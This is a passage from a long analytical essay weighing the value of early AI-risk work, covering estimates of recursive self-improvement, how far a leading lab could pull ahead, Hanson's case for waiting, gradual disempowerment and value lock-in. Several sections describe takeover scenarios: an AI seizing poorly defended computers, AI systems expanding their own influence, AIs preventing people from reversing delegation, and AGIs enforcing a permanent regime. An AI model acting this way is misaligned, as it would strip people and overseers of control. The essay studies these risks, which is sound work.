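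For AI software, most estimates of r are closer to 1. Eth and Davidson report figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. Its median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1.

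Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, were less convinced. They also found central estimates above 1 when they used the number of published papers to measure research effort, but the uncertainty was very large. Counting papers on language models misses work borrowed from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which owe a lot to research on computer vision. The formula comes from studies of whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. It also has no limit on how much work can happen at the same time, so it implies that enough researchers could make infinite progress almost immediately.

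Ho and Whitfill's most damaging point is that AI researchers need chips to train experimental models. They estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If the number of chips is fixed, only the remaining third can grow with the AI workforce, so r has to be divided by three. All their estimates then fall below 1, the threshold for an explosion. Eth and Davidson expect experiments to need less computing as software improves, as has happened in the past, so they think an explosion could happen despite this limit. Ho and Whitfill want to test how much research depends on computing by randomly giving researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

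The number of chips might not stay fixed either. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider two further loops, one through chip technology and one through chip production, in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* These could keep progress going after software alone had stalled. But a company can run the software loop in its own data centres, whereas making more chips takes factories and suppliers. If an explosion needs those, it will probably be slower, and more people will have a share in it.

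### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close AI was to the threshold. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing for training. It happens in their model if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

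The return to research is the same quantity as r. They set it at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on AI ability at about 6.5, based on how computing relates to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The remaining factor must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

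Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point had raised engineers' productivity by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores sixteen points lower. At that time, nobody had conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high. If AI really made engineers 1.4 to 2 times as productive, the range in another survey they cite, each point raised productivity by only 2% to 4%.

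The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, so 9% would be enough. Averaging over sixteen points could also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the last five points alone, each of those points raised it by 15%. The researchers think the effect is probably increasing.

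Two of the nine, Whitfill and Cunningham, described the calculation as "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. They said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also co-wrote the 2025 paper on experiments, so the two sets of estimates are not entirely independent.

Anthropic said that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These numbers exaggerate how much AI speeds up research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can get at most twice as much done. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, especially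 if AI writes longer programs than people do.

Another, more relevant measure from Anthropic compares research decisions made by humans and by Claude. Models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and by April 2026 a newer one, Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time. But making better choices at individual steps is not the same as running a research programme, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still describes full self-improvement as a future possibility.

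OpenAI's figures measure how much AI it uses. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, though that share may have started very small. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steepest part of the rise came when staff got access to a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Researchers probably find the AI useful, since they use so much of it, but heavy use doesn't show how much it speeds up their research.

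It may be hard to tell when AI crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to describe whether each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of systems. The number can cross the threshold of 1 before anyone notices progress speeding up. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

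### How far ahead would the winner be?

Hanson approached this question by imagining several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm finishes ahead of the others. Rivals stay close if information leaks and they can copy the leader, and shared standards make copying easier. They also stay close if firms need inputs from one another, because the leader's gains then benefit its suppliers. The leader's margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices ("lumpy design") or if winning once makes it easier to win again ("cumulative advantage").

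He thought that history had become less winner-take-all. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors, mainly, he believed, because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list and put most weight on cumulative advantage and on how quickly a competitor can feed its output back into its own work. He added that an AI could take over badly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Rivals couldn't share control of those computers the way they can share a useful design.

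Leaks are common in AI. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI often draws on academic research, and that residual connections reached language models from another field. But a leader may still be able to keep its progress secret. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of positions, one reader observed that if an AI took two years to rise and the world noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult, but it has been done. Other readers mentioned Google and hedge funds, which have kept their source code private. Whether a leader stays ahead depends partly on what its rivals need to copy, since a published idea can spread in a day but a large collection of code and data may stay inside the company.

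The design of today's systems seems to depend less on a few large insights than Yudkowsky expected. Cunningham and colleagues describe training as a set of processes that AI will probably improve at different rates, so that the slowest one holds back the rest. A process that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. They also cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. These points favour Hanson's picture of many small improvements. Cunningham and colleagues still allow for a large jump, because an AI that started out good only at optimizing software might discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, and its abilities could then broaden quickly.

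An early lead builds on itself more now than it did in Engelbart's day. His mouse helped anyone who used it, whereas an AI company can reserve its best system for its own researchers. Better AI also brings in revenue to buy more chips. The computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the small team that Yudkowsky imagined is now unlikely to win. The likely contenders are large companies and states. By Hanson's reasoning, having only a few of them makes it easier for the best to finish well ahead of the second best.

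So far, at least two rivals have been advancing together. Anthropic's fourfold survey result dates from April 2026, and OpenAI reported its hundredfold increase in July. If the loop is getting stronger, it is getting stronger at both companies. Sharing discoveries could even cause an explosion that no company could produce alone. A discovery may be too weak to set off further progress in one laboratory, but strong enough once five laboratories build on it and publish what they find. That explosion would be spread across the world, so p would not include it.

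### When does a lead become decisive?

How much a three-month head start matters depends on r. Suppose two projects follow the same path and never copy each other, but one starts three months later. If r is 1 and the software gets twice as good every month, the leader is always eight times ahead. If the first doubling still takes a month but r is 0.7, the leader's software is about five times better when the follower starts, but less than twice as good by day 300. If r is 3 instead, the leader completes its fifth doubling on day 73, before the follower has begun.

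The number of chips matters as well. A project with 10% of the world's AI chips needs software more than nine times as efficient as everyone else's to do more AI work than all of them combined. If efficiency triples each year, a ninefold advantage requires a two-year lead, and a three-month lead gives an advantage of only about 30%. If efficiency doubles every month, a lead of a little over three months is enough. A close race today is therefore weak evidence that the race would stay close if progress were faster. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in "effective capabilities and power over the world". Rankings of public models are also a poor guide, because they compare only what companies have released, and a company might keep its main improvements to itself, as Hanson's UberTool planned to do.

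Rivals can cancel a leading project's advantage by copying its methods. If they obtain each new method within two weeks, a project that doubles its software every month is never more than about 40% ahead. If they need six months, it can be 64 times ahead. Faster research gives rivals less time to copy, but better AI might also help them work out what the leader has done. There is no good estimate of which effect would be larger.

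More AI work does not necessarily bring more power. To have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let its holder take control of the world, the holder would have to be able to overcome armies, police forces and the people who run power stations. Local opposition may also be an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company that depends on other people for chips and electricity is vulnerable for as long as they can cut off the supply.

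AI might also accelerate only in abilities that aren't enough for conquest. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software while AI improved slowly at messier tasks. An AI with those strengths might be able to break into computers, as Yudkowsky feared, but not to run factories or win a war.

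However, a government could need a much smaller technical lead than a company would, because it already has an army and a police force. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. A dominant AI can be one working with its makers, so a takeover of this kind would count if it left them stronger than the rest of the world combined.

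### What this does to p

The chance of a surge is harder to dismiss than it was in 2008. AI now does much of the work of making AI, and the main estimate for its effect on research is 9% per point, below a threshold of 15%. Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is more than the gap between them. The computing bottleneck is the best reason to expect a surge to fade, but it remains untested.

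Forecasts give a rough upper limit on p for the next few years. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, gave a median of 8%. The event is hard to imagine by 2029 without at least that much acceleration, so anyone who accepts these forecasts should put p for that period below 20% or 8%, depending on which group they trust. However, the forecasters had not seen the evidence from 2026.

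The chance of a single winner lowers p further, and no survey covers it. If that chance is one in ten, the ceilings become 0.8% and 2%, and if it is one in three, they become about 3% and 7%. The evidence on today's leaks and supply chains favours the lower chance, but it comes from a period of slower growth, when rivals had more time to catch up. Over a whole century p could be much higher, since the computing bottleneck and the current balance between companies may not last that long. A p of 1% or more is reasonable on this evidence, but so is a lower one for someone who expects discoveries to spread faster than any project can exploit them.

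## Does the leverage disappear if the change is gradual or shared?

If the event has around a 1% chance of happening, the value of early work on AI depends largely on what else could go wrong. In 2017, when far more people were working on AI risk than in 2008, Hanson argued that ordinary institutions could handle nearly everything except the event itself.

### Hanson's argument from organisations

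Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than individuals, and Hanson considers most of them smarter too. Yet they remain largely under control, and none has destroyed the world. Their managers have good reasons to prevent an organisation from going rogue, since that would waste its owners' investment and expose them to lawsuits and retaliation. Outsiders rarely know what motivates an organisation and don't approve its actions in advance, but they can sue it if it harms them, switch to a competitor, shun it for breaking social norms, or shut it out of political coalitions.

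Hanson saw no reason these methods should stop working on organisations that use AI. He thought the makers of an AI should worry about losing control of it, but everyone else could mostly wait and deal with problems later.

Hanson allowed two exceptions. The first is a small project that could outgrow the rest of the world within hours or months. Nobody could sue it, compete with it or outvote it, so safety would depend on its initial design. The second is for people who want today's humans to keep tight control over all later generations, including artificial ones. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to the next, despite its wills and contracts. Hanson thought this loss of control would be very hard to prevent and doubted that it was worth preventing. For anyone who agrees, a low p means early work on AI risk has a low value for society.

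Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, applied the same reasoning to coups and accidents. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, might do substantial damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but owners and governments already face that danger from human managers and generals. For cars and planes that could hurt bystanders, he thought liability insurance was enough.

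Insurance works when failures are small and separate, so an insurer can pay for a crashed plane but not for a lost war. Hanson's comparison with coups also assumes that most armies stay under control while one goes wrong. If many armies used copies of the same AI, one flaw could affect them all at once.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later summary of Hanson's position, objects that an AI could be far more intelligent than any organisation, so people's success in controlling organisations is little reassurance that they could control an AI. A commenter answered that an AI becomes that intelligent only after its sudden rise, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice the early stages. Another reader thought the owners might still fail to notice, because developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop a training run when an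 AI acquired them.

### What a low p leaves out

The formula used so far counts only the benefits of an effort if the event happens. A fuller version adds the benefits if it doesn't:

value of an effort = p × d × V + (1 − p) × d₂ × V₂

Here V₂ is the value at stake in a world without the event, and d₂ is how much the effort improves the odds of a good outcome there. If Hanson is right, the second term is small, either because ordinary institutions keep the stakes (V₂) low or because people who start later can do the work at least as well (which lowers d₂).

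With p at 1%, the second term is larger than the first if d₂ × V₂ is more than about a hundredth of d × V. Suppose an effort improves the odds equally in both worlds, but only a tenth as much is at stake without the event. The second term is then almost ten times the first. A low p is therefore not enough to settle the matter, because it gives the dangers of gradual change more weight, and Hanson has to be right about those dangers too.

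### The case for waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson agreed that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but thought it was too soon. He argued that people who wait will know more about the systems they have to control and can spend the money they saved in the meantime. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police, at a time when founding a field of nuclear studies would have been absurd.

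Hanson's advice depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. If AI arrives in a single jump, and the average wait is two centuries, it has about a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year. He called that "pretty high" and accepted that it would justify starting at once. If AI needs thousands of small steps, it might come 10% earlier or later than expected, but people will see it approaching. He expected small steps, as in his debate with Yudkowsky.

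The philosopher Toby Ord had worked through the same problem five years earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called the main reason for waiting "nearsightedness". Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe might then learn that another danger was greater, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

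Other kinds of work are worth more if they come first:

- Finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- Training pays off for longer if it comes at the start of a career.
- An hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't add a storey to a skyscraper before finishing the one below. Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

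Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, pointed out to Ord that specific early research can also be a hedge against the danger coming sooner than expected. If it does, few people will have worked on it by then, so each person's contribution will count for more. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance the danger arrives after researchers have put in a total of 1,000 years of work, and a 90% chance it arrives after 100,000. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total, that year is worth 100 times as much in the early case. Even though the early case is less likely, it contributes about eleven times as much as the late one to the extra year's expected value. Planning only for the most likely date can therefore be a mistake. Ord's later essay, *Broad Timelines*, recommends a portfolio of work because nobody knows when AI will transform the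 world.

Hanson's advice to save money is also much stronger over long periods. At a real return of 3% a year, savings double in about 24 years but grow by only 16% in five. A donor who expects the crucial period within five years gains little by waiting, unless what they learn in the meantime is worth a lot.

Events since 2008 give some support to both sides. Much of the early debate was wasted on hand-coded AI, because engineers ended up training AI on data instead. This is the kind of waste we would expect from nearsightedness. But early recruitment helped create a field that now has a few thousand people.

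The case for waiting is weaker in 2026 than when Hanson made it. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that useful preparation needed concrete designs to study. AI systems now write most of the code at a leading AI company. Even if Hanson was right about the distant future, researchers can study how these systems fail, which nobody in the year 1000 could have done with nuclear weapons. Ord expected the best career advice to move from building a movement towards specialist technical work as the danger came closer, and that shift now looks due.

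### Losing control without a takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Hanson that AI probably wouldn't go wrong through a sudden takeover, but he thinks gradual change could still end in catastrophe. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen. In one, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and society drifts away from what they want but can't measure. In the other, training produces AI systems that tend to expand their own influence, until things suddenly break down.

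Hanson read this as a claim that smart agents are harder to supervise. He told AI Impacts that economists' research on how employers control employees and other agents doesn't support it. When Christiano said this wasn't his point, Hanson took him to be worried about wealth changing hands, which any large social change can cause. He added that a bad outcome isn't in itself a reason to start working on it long in advance.

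A better reason is that people may lose the ability to undo their decisions before they see the harm. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world where people have delegated all the work to 100 billion AI "employees". If people then change their minds, they have nobody else to do the work, and the AIs can stop them from reversing the change. If he is right, people have only a limited time to reverse even a gradual change, and they may not notice when it runs out.

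*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose their influence over economies and governments without any AI plotting against them. People exert this influence deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does all this work better, people will lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence will weaken.

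Their argument undermines each of the four restraints that Hanson relies on. Competition could push firms to remove human oversight, because those that kept it would be slower and lose business. AI might make laws too complex for people to understand or use. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape public opinion, and so the norms by which people judge them. In politics, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their people.

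One restraint might make up for the failure of another. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would then serve people only if the government chose to make it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the whole process.

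Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People fight back when a technology threatens them, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. The professionals who may lose their jobs to AI could be better placed to organise than those workers were. He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

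Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose influence in the same way or without resisting. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where influence comes from, resistance will be most effective before AI has replaced most workers, which is a reason to act early even if society resists.

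### Many hard decisions in a short time

Change shared across the world can still be too fast for the institutions Hanson trusts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that each year the computing available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold and AI becomes about ten times more efficient to run. Together, these make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI research effort equals human research effort, AI soon does nearly all the research. In a summary of the paper, they say they would expect very rapid progress even if AI didn't improve its own software.

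To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People and institutions don't speed up along with technology, so it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and parliaments can still correct mistakes, but far fewer of them before the next problem arrives.

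MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that everything depends on whether the first very powerful AI has the right goals. They list other challenges, such as new weapons, leaders who use AI to seize power, the legal rights of digital beings, and claims to resources in space. AI advisers could help with many of these. But some will arrive before people have advisers they can trust, and some solutions are only possible before then. For example, companies or countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but once one has won, it would have much less reason to agree.

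Their timetable could easily be too fast. They accept that drug trials and other slow experiments would hold back some fields, and the growth rates they use come from trends that may not last. Still, institutions would struggle even if a century of progress took thirty years instead of ten.

### One event or twenty decisions

The best way to help can change completely even if the total at stake stays the same. Suppose a single event decides everything in one world, and the good outcome is worth 100 units more than the bad one. In another world, twenty decisions are worth 5 units each, so the total is again 100.

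In each world, a donor can fund one of two projects. The first works on the goals of one AI and raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points, but only for one decision. The second improves institutions, perhaps by giving governments better advice or spreading control of computer chips across more countries. It raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.02 percentage points for every decision.

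| Project | One event worth 100 units | Twenty decisions worth 5 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping one AI's goals | 0.1 units | 0.005 units |
| Improving institutions | 0.02 units | 0.02 units |

Shaping the AI's goals is five times better in the first world, but improving institutions is four times better in the second. The difference could be even larger, because institutions may have no time to react to a sudden event, and improving them would then achieve almost nothing in the first world.

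Technical work doesn't always belong in the top row. A method for giving AI reliable goals could affect many of the twenty decisions if every company used it. At 0.1 points per decision, it would do as much good as the institutional project if it affected four of them.

Real decisions are also linked. Whoever controls the supply of chips, for example, may strongly influence what happens later. Suppose that a good outcome in the first decision raises the chance of a good one in each of the other nineteen by 10 percentage points. The first decision is then worth 14.5 units instead of 5: its own 5 plus a tenth of the remaining 95. Work on that decision alone is still worth less than improving institutions, but the two are about equal if the increase is 20 points. If the first decision settles all the others, it is worth the full 100 units, and the second world is equivalent to the first. Leverage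 can therefore be concentrated in one decision even if no AI suddenly outgrows the rest.

Part of Hanson's argument still holds after this comparison. The table is based on the assumption that the donor's money goes equally far in both worlds. But if change is slow and public, voters, companies, unions and governments will also try to influence those twenty decisions, and most of them have much more money. One donor will usually make less difference there than in a field that nobody else takes seriously. Any one person can therefore have less value leverage in the second world, even if the future is just as much at stake.

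### Do problems appear early and get corrected?

In his 2022 scenario, Hanson predicts that people will mostly deal with AI's problems as they come up, and we can start to check this. The evidence by 2026 suggests that people do react early. Jedlička lists union action against the use of AI in creative work, hunger strikes to halt development of the most advanced systems, and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. The European Union and China have adopted binding rules, while the United States has relied mainly on voluntary ones. Local opponents have also stopped some American data-centre projects.

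There is less evidence that these reactions solve the problems. Jedlička himself considers the protests too small to stop the spread of AI. The most successful opponents had something companies still needed, such as film scripts or permission to build, and knew what they stood to lose. A gradual loss of influence may not produce such obvious victims, so Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes. Until someone collects those figures, a lack of visible trouble is weak evidence that Hanson is right about this danger.

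Incidents in which a company loses control of its own AI test Hanson's view more directly. If the company notices, contains the damage and fixes the fault, it has done what he expects owners to do. But the fix also has to work on the next, more capable system. If the same kind of failure keeps returning, or companies carry on despite a known fault because they fear falling behind, competition is making the problem worse instead of restraining it.

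Even a series of successful repairs would be a poor reason to leave the field. Each failure gives researchers a fault in a real system to study, and Hanson objected to early work mainly because researchers had no such faults to study.

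## How long would the outcome last?

A sudden takeover or a series of gradual decisions matters much to the distant future only if the results last. Bostrom's lower estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives counts a billion lives per century for ten million centuries. If a good outcome lasted only 500 years, just five of those centuries would count, and V would be 5 billion lives, two million times less.

With 5 billion lives at stake, the donors' $100 million would save 50,000 lives if spent on AI work and 20,000 if given to ordinary charities. AI work would then be two and a half times better, not five million times. If d were ten times lower, AI work would save 5,000 lives, fewer than the charities would.

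Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute's critic, later wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it rested on some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. Riedel then wrote a fuller case, *AGI and Lock-in*, with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

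### How values could outlast the people who hold them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. *What is lock-in* reports Riedel's strict definition of lock-in, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they never change. *AGI and Lock-in* uses a looser definition, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply.

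MacAskill adopts the looser version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), because a society can keep changing and still be affected by one moment in its past. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its form of government might change many times afterwards, but the distant future could still be better or worse depending on which country had won.

He also summarizes how Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruler could preserve a set of values indefinitely. Suppose one government or company dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent.

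1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It lets that AGI run the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original and uses it to check that they still have the same goals.

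No human institution can do the last of these, reloading the original to ask what it meant. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, whereas American judges have to work out what men who died two centuries ago meant. A digital copy can also match its original exactly. If ten copies in separate places each have a 1% chance of failing in a given decade, the chance that all ten fail in that decade is 10⁻²⁰. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a war or a saboteur might destroy all ten together.

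Human rulers also lose power because they die, their successors want different things, or rivals or new inventions take them by surprise. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove each of these causes. He imagines a Stalin who trains an AGI to imitate him and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Rulers could design new citizens, most of them AIs, to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need to spy on them. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new technology would disrupt the regime.

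Control of space could make a lead permanent even without a world government. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that a country or company that claimed enough of the solar system's resources could outgrow all the others without fighting them. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the galaxy. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

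A regime would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At that rate, the government needs 27 stages to pass a billion years. Its chance of lasting that long is 76% if each stage has a 99% chance of success, but only 6% if each has a 90% chance. So it is likely to last a billion years only if every stage is almost certain to succeed, even though each is twice as long as the one before.

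### What has happened to regimes so far

MacAskill lists religious and political purges to show how often rulers try to entrench their values. Most of the attempts he lists soon failed. Mary I of England ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed it. Pol Pot's government abolished religion in Cambodia and fell within four years. One purge did have a lasting effect. A crusade in southern France killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and the sect had vanished by 1350. But eliminating a rival creed did not keep the Church's own in place, and two centuries later it lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism.

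The American constitution is still in force after more than two centuries, although Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that "no society can make a perpetual constitution" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill suggests that if the United States builds the first superintelligence, the constitution's framers may turn out to have passed some of their liberal values on to the very distant future. But Americans have since abolished slavery and given women the vote, so later generations have kept the framework and used it to enact values of their own.

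Hanson expects this pattern to continue, because each generation has lost control to the next. In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he said that people eagerly change their values about work, family and death, and that the winners of each struggle then celebrate the change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he agrees that the future might be very big and that this matters a lot, but singles out value lock-in as his point of disagreement.

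MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. He is right that a record of mortal rulers with foreign enemies is weak evidence about a world without either. But there is no evidence from such a world, and a billion years is about four million times as long as the American constitution has lasted.

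Copying the AGI perfectly also doesn't settle how to interpret the constitution in new situations. If a citizen can copy herself a thousand times before an election, the regime has to decide whether to count her as one voter or a thousand, and the founders may never have considered the question. The regime could reload the original AGI to judge, but it wouldn't have considered the question either. Either answer could lead to a society the founders would have rejected, even if nobody tampers with the AGI's goals.

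### If the danger never ends

The future could also be short because one catastrophe follows another. Thorstad, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022; later version published as *High risk, low reward*, 2023), extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show how much this matters. In the simplest case, humanity has the same chance h of extinction in every century, and each century it survives is worth v.

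Once humanity has survived this century, the total value, counting this century, is on average

v + (1 − h)v + (1 − h)²v + … = v ÷ h

At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries' worth. Now suppose that an effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from h to (1 − f)h, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × h, so the gain is

f × h × (v ÷ h) = f × v

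Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. The expected value of a five-century future therefore rises by half a century, from four centuries to four and a half.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. If h is 2%, halving this century's risk adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival, but survival is now worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Removing this century's risk gains one century, even though the sum includes infinitely many centuries. In the earlier notation, f × h corresponds to p × d, and V is v ÷ h. V is small if the risk stays high, which weakens the common argument that AI work matters because the danger is very high.

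Some efforts might also make later centuries safer. For example, a new international body could halve the risk in every century. If the risk started at 20% per century, halving it would be worth five centuries, and even a permanent 90% cut would be worth only 45.

Thorstad's cap is less secure if later centuries are worth more than this one. He allows for steady growth in their value. If a century's value is proportional to its position, counting this century as the first, then halving a 20% risk this century is worth 2.5 times the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of the position, the figure is 22.5. A sudden jump makes a far bigger difference. If every century from the fourth onwards has a million times as many lives as this one, halving this century's risk is worth about 256,000 present centuries, even if the risk stays at 20% in every later century.

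Thorstad doubts that growth will be so fast, because demographers expect the human population to shrink and because people would have to start settling space soon for that to help much. These are good reasons to doubt a jump in the number of biological humans, but they are weaker for minds that run on computers, because the number of those minds depends on chips and energy rather than birth rates.

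### If the danger ends soon

The other way to keep V large is for the risk to fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan thought a civilization might pass through a dangerous period between acquiring powerful technology and learning to control it.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries instead of five. Halving this century's risk still adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but 10% of 1,000 is 100 centuries, 200 times as much as before.

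The danger has to end quickly as well as almost completely. The table uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the gain, in centuries' worth of value, from the same effort, which halves a 20% risk this century.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 41 | 14 | 1.9 |
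| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 410 | 135 | 15 |

Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but has a long life ahead if they survive, should put a lot of effort into surviving. If they faced the same odds every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and Thorstad thinks they would do better to enjoy the time they had.

Unless populations grow enormously, influencing even a dangerous event like this has astronomical value only if a good outcome would also make the following centuries very safe.

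### Would a singleton end the danger?

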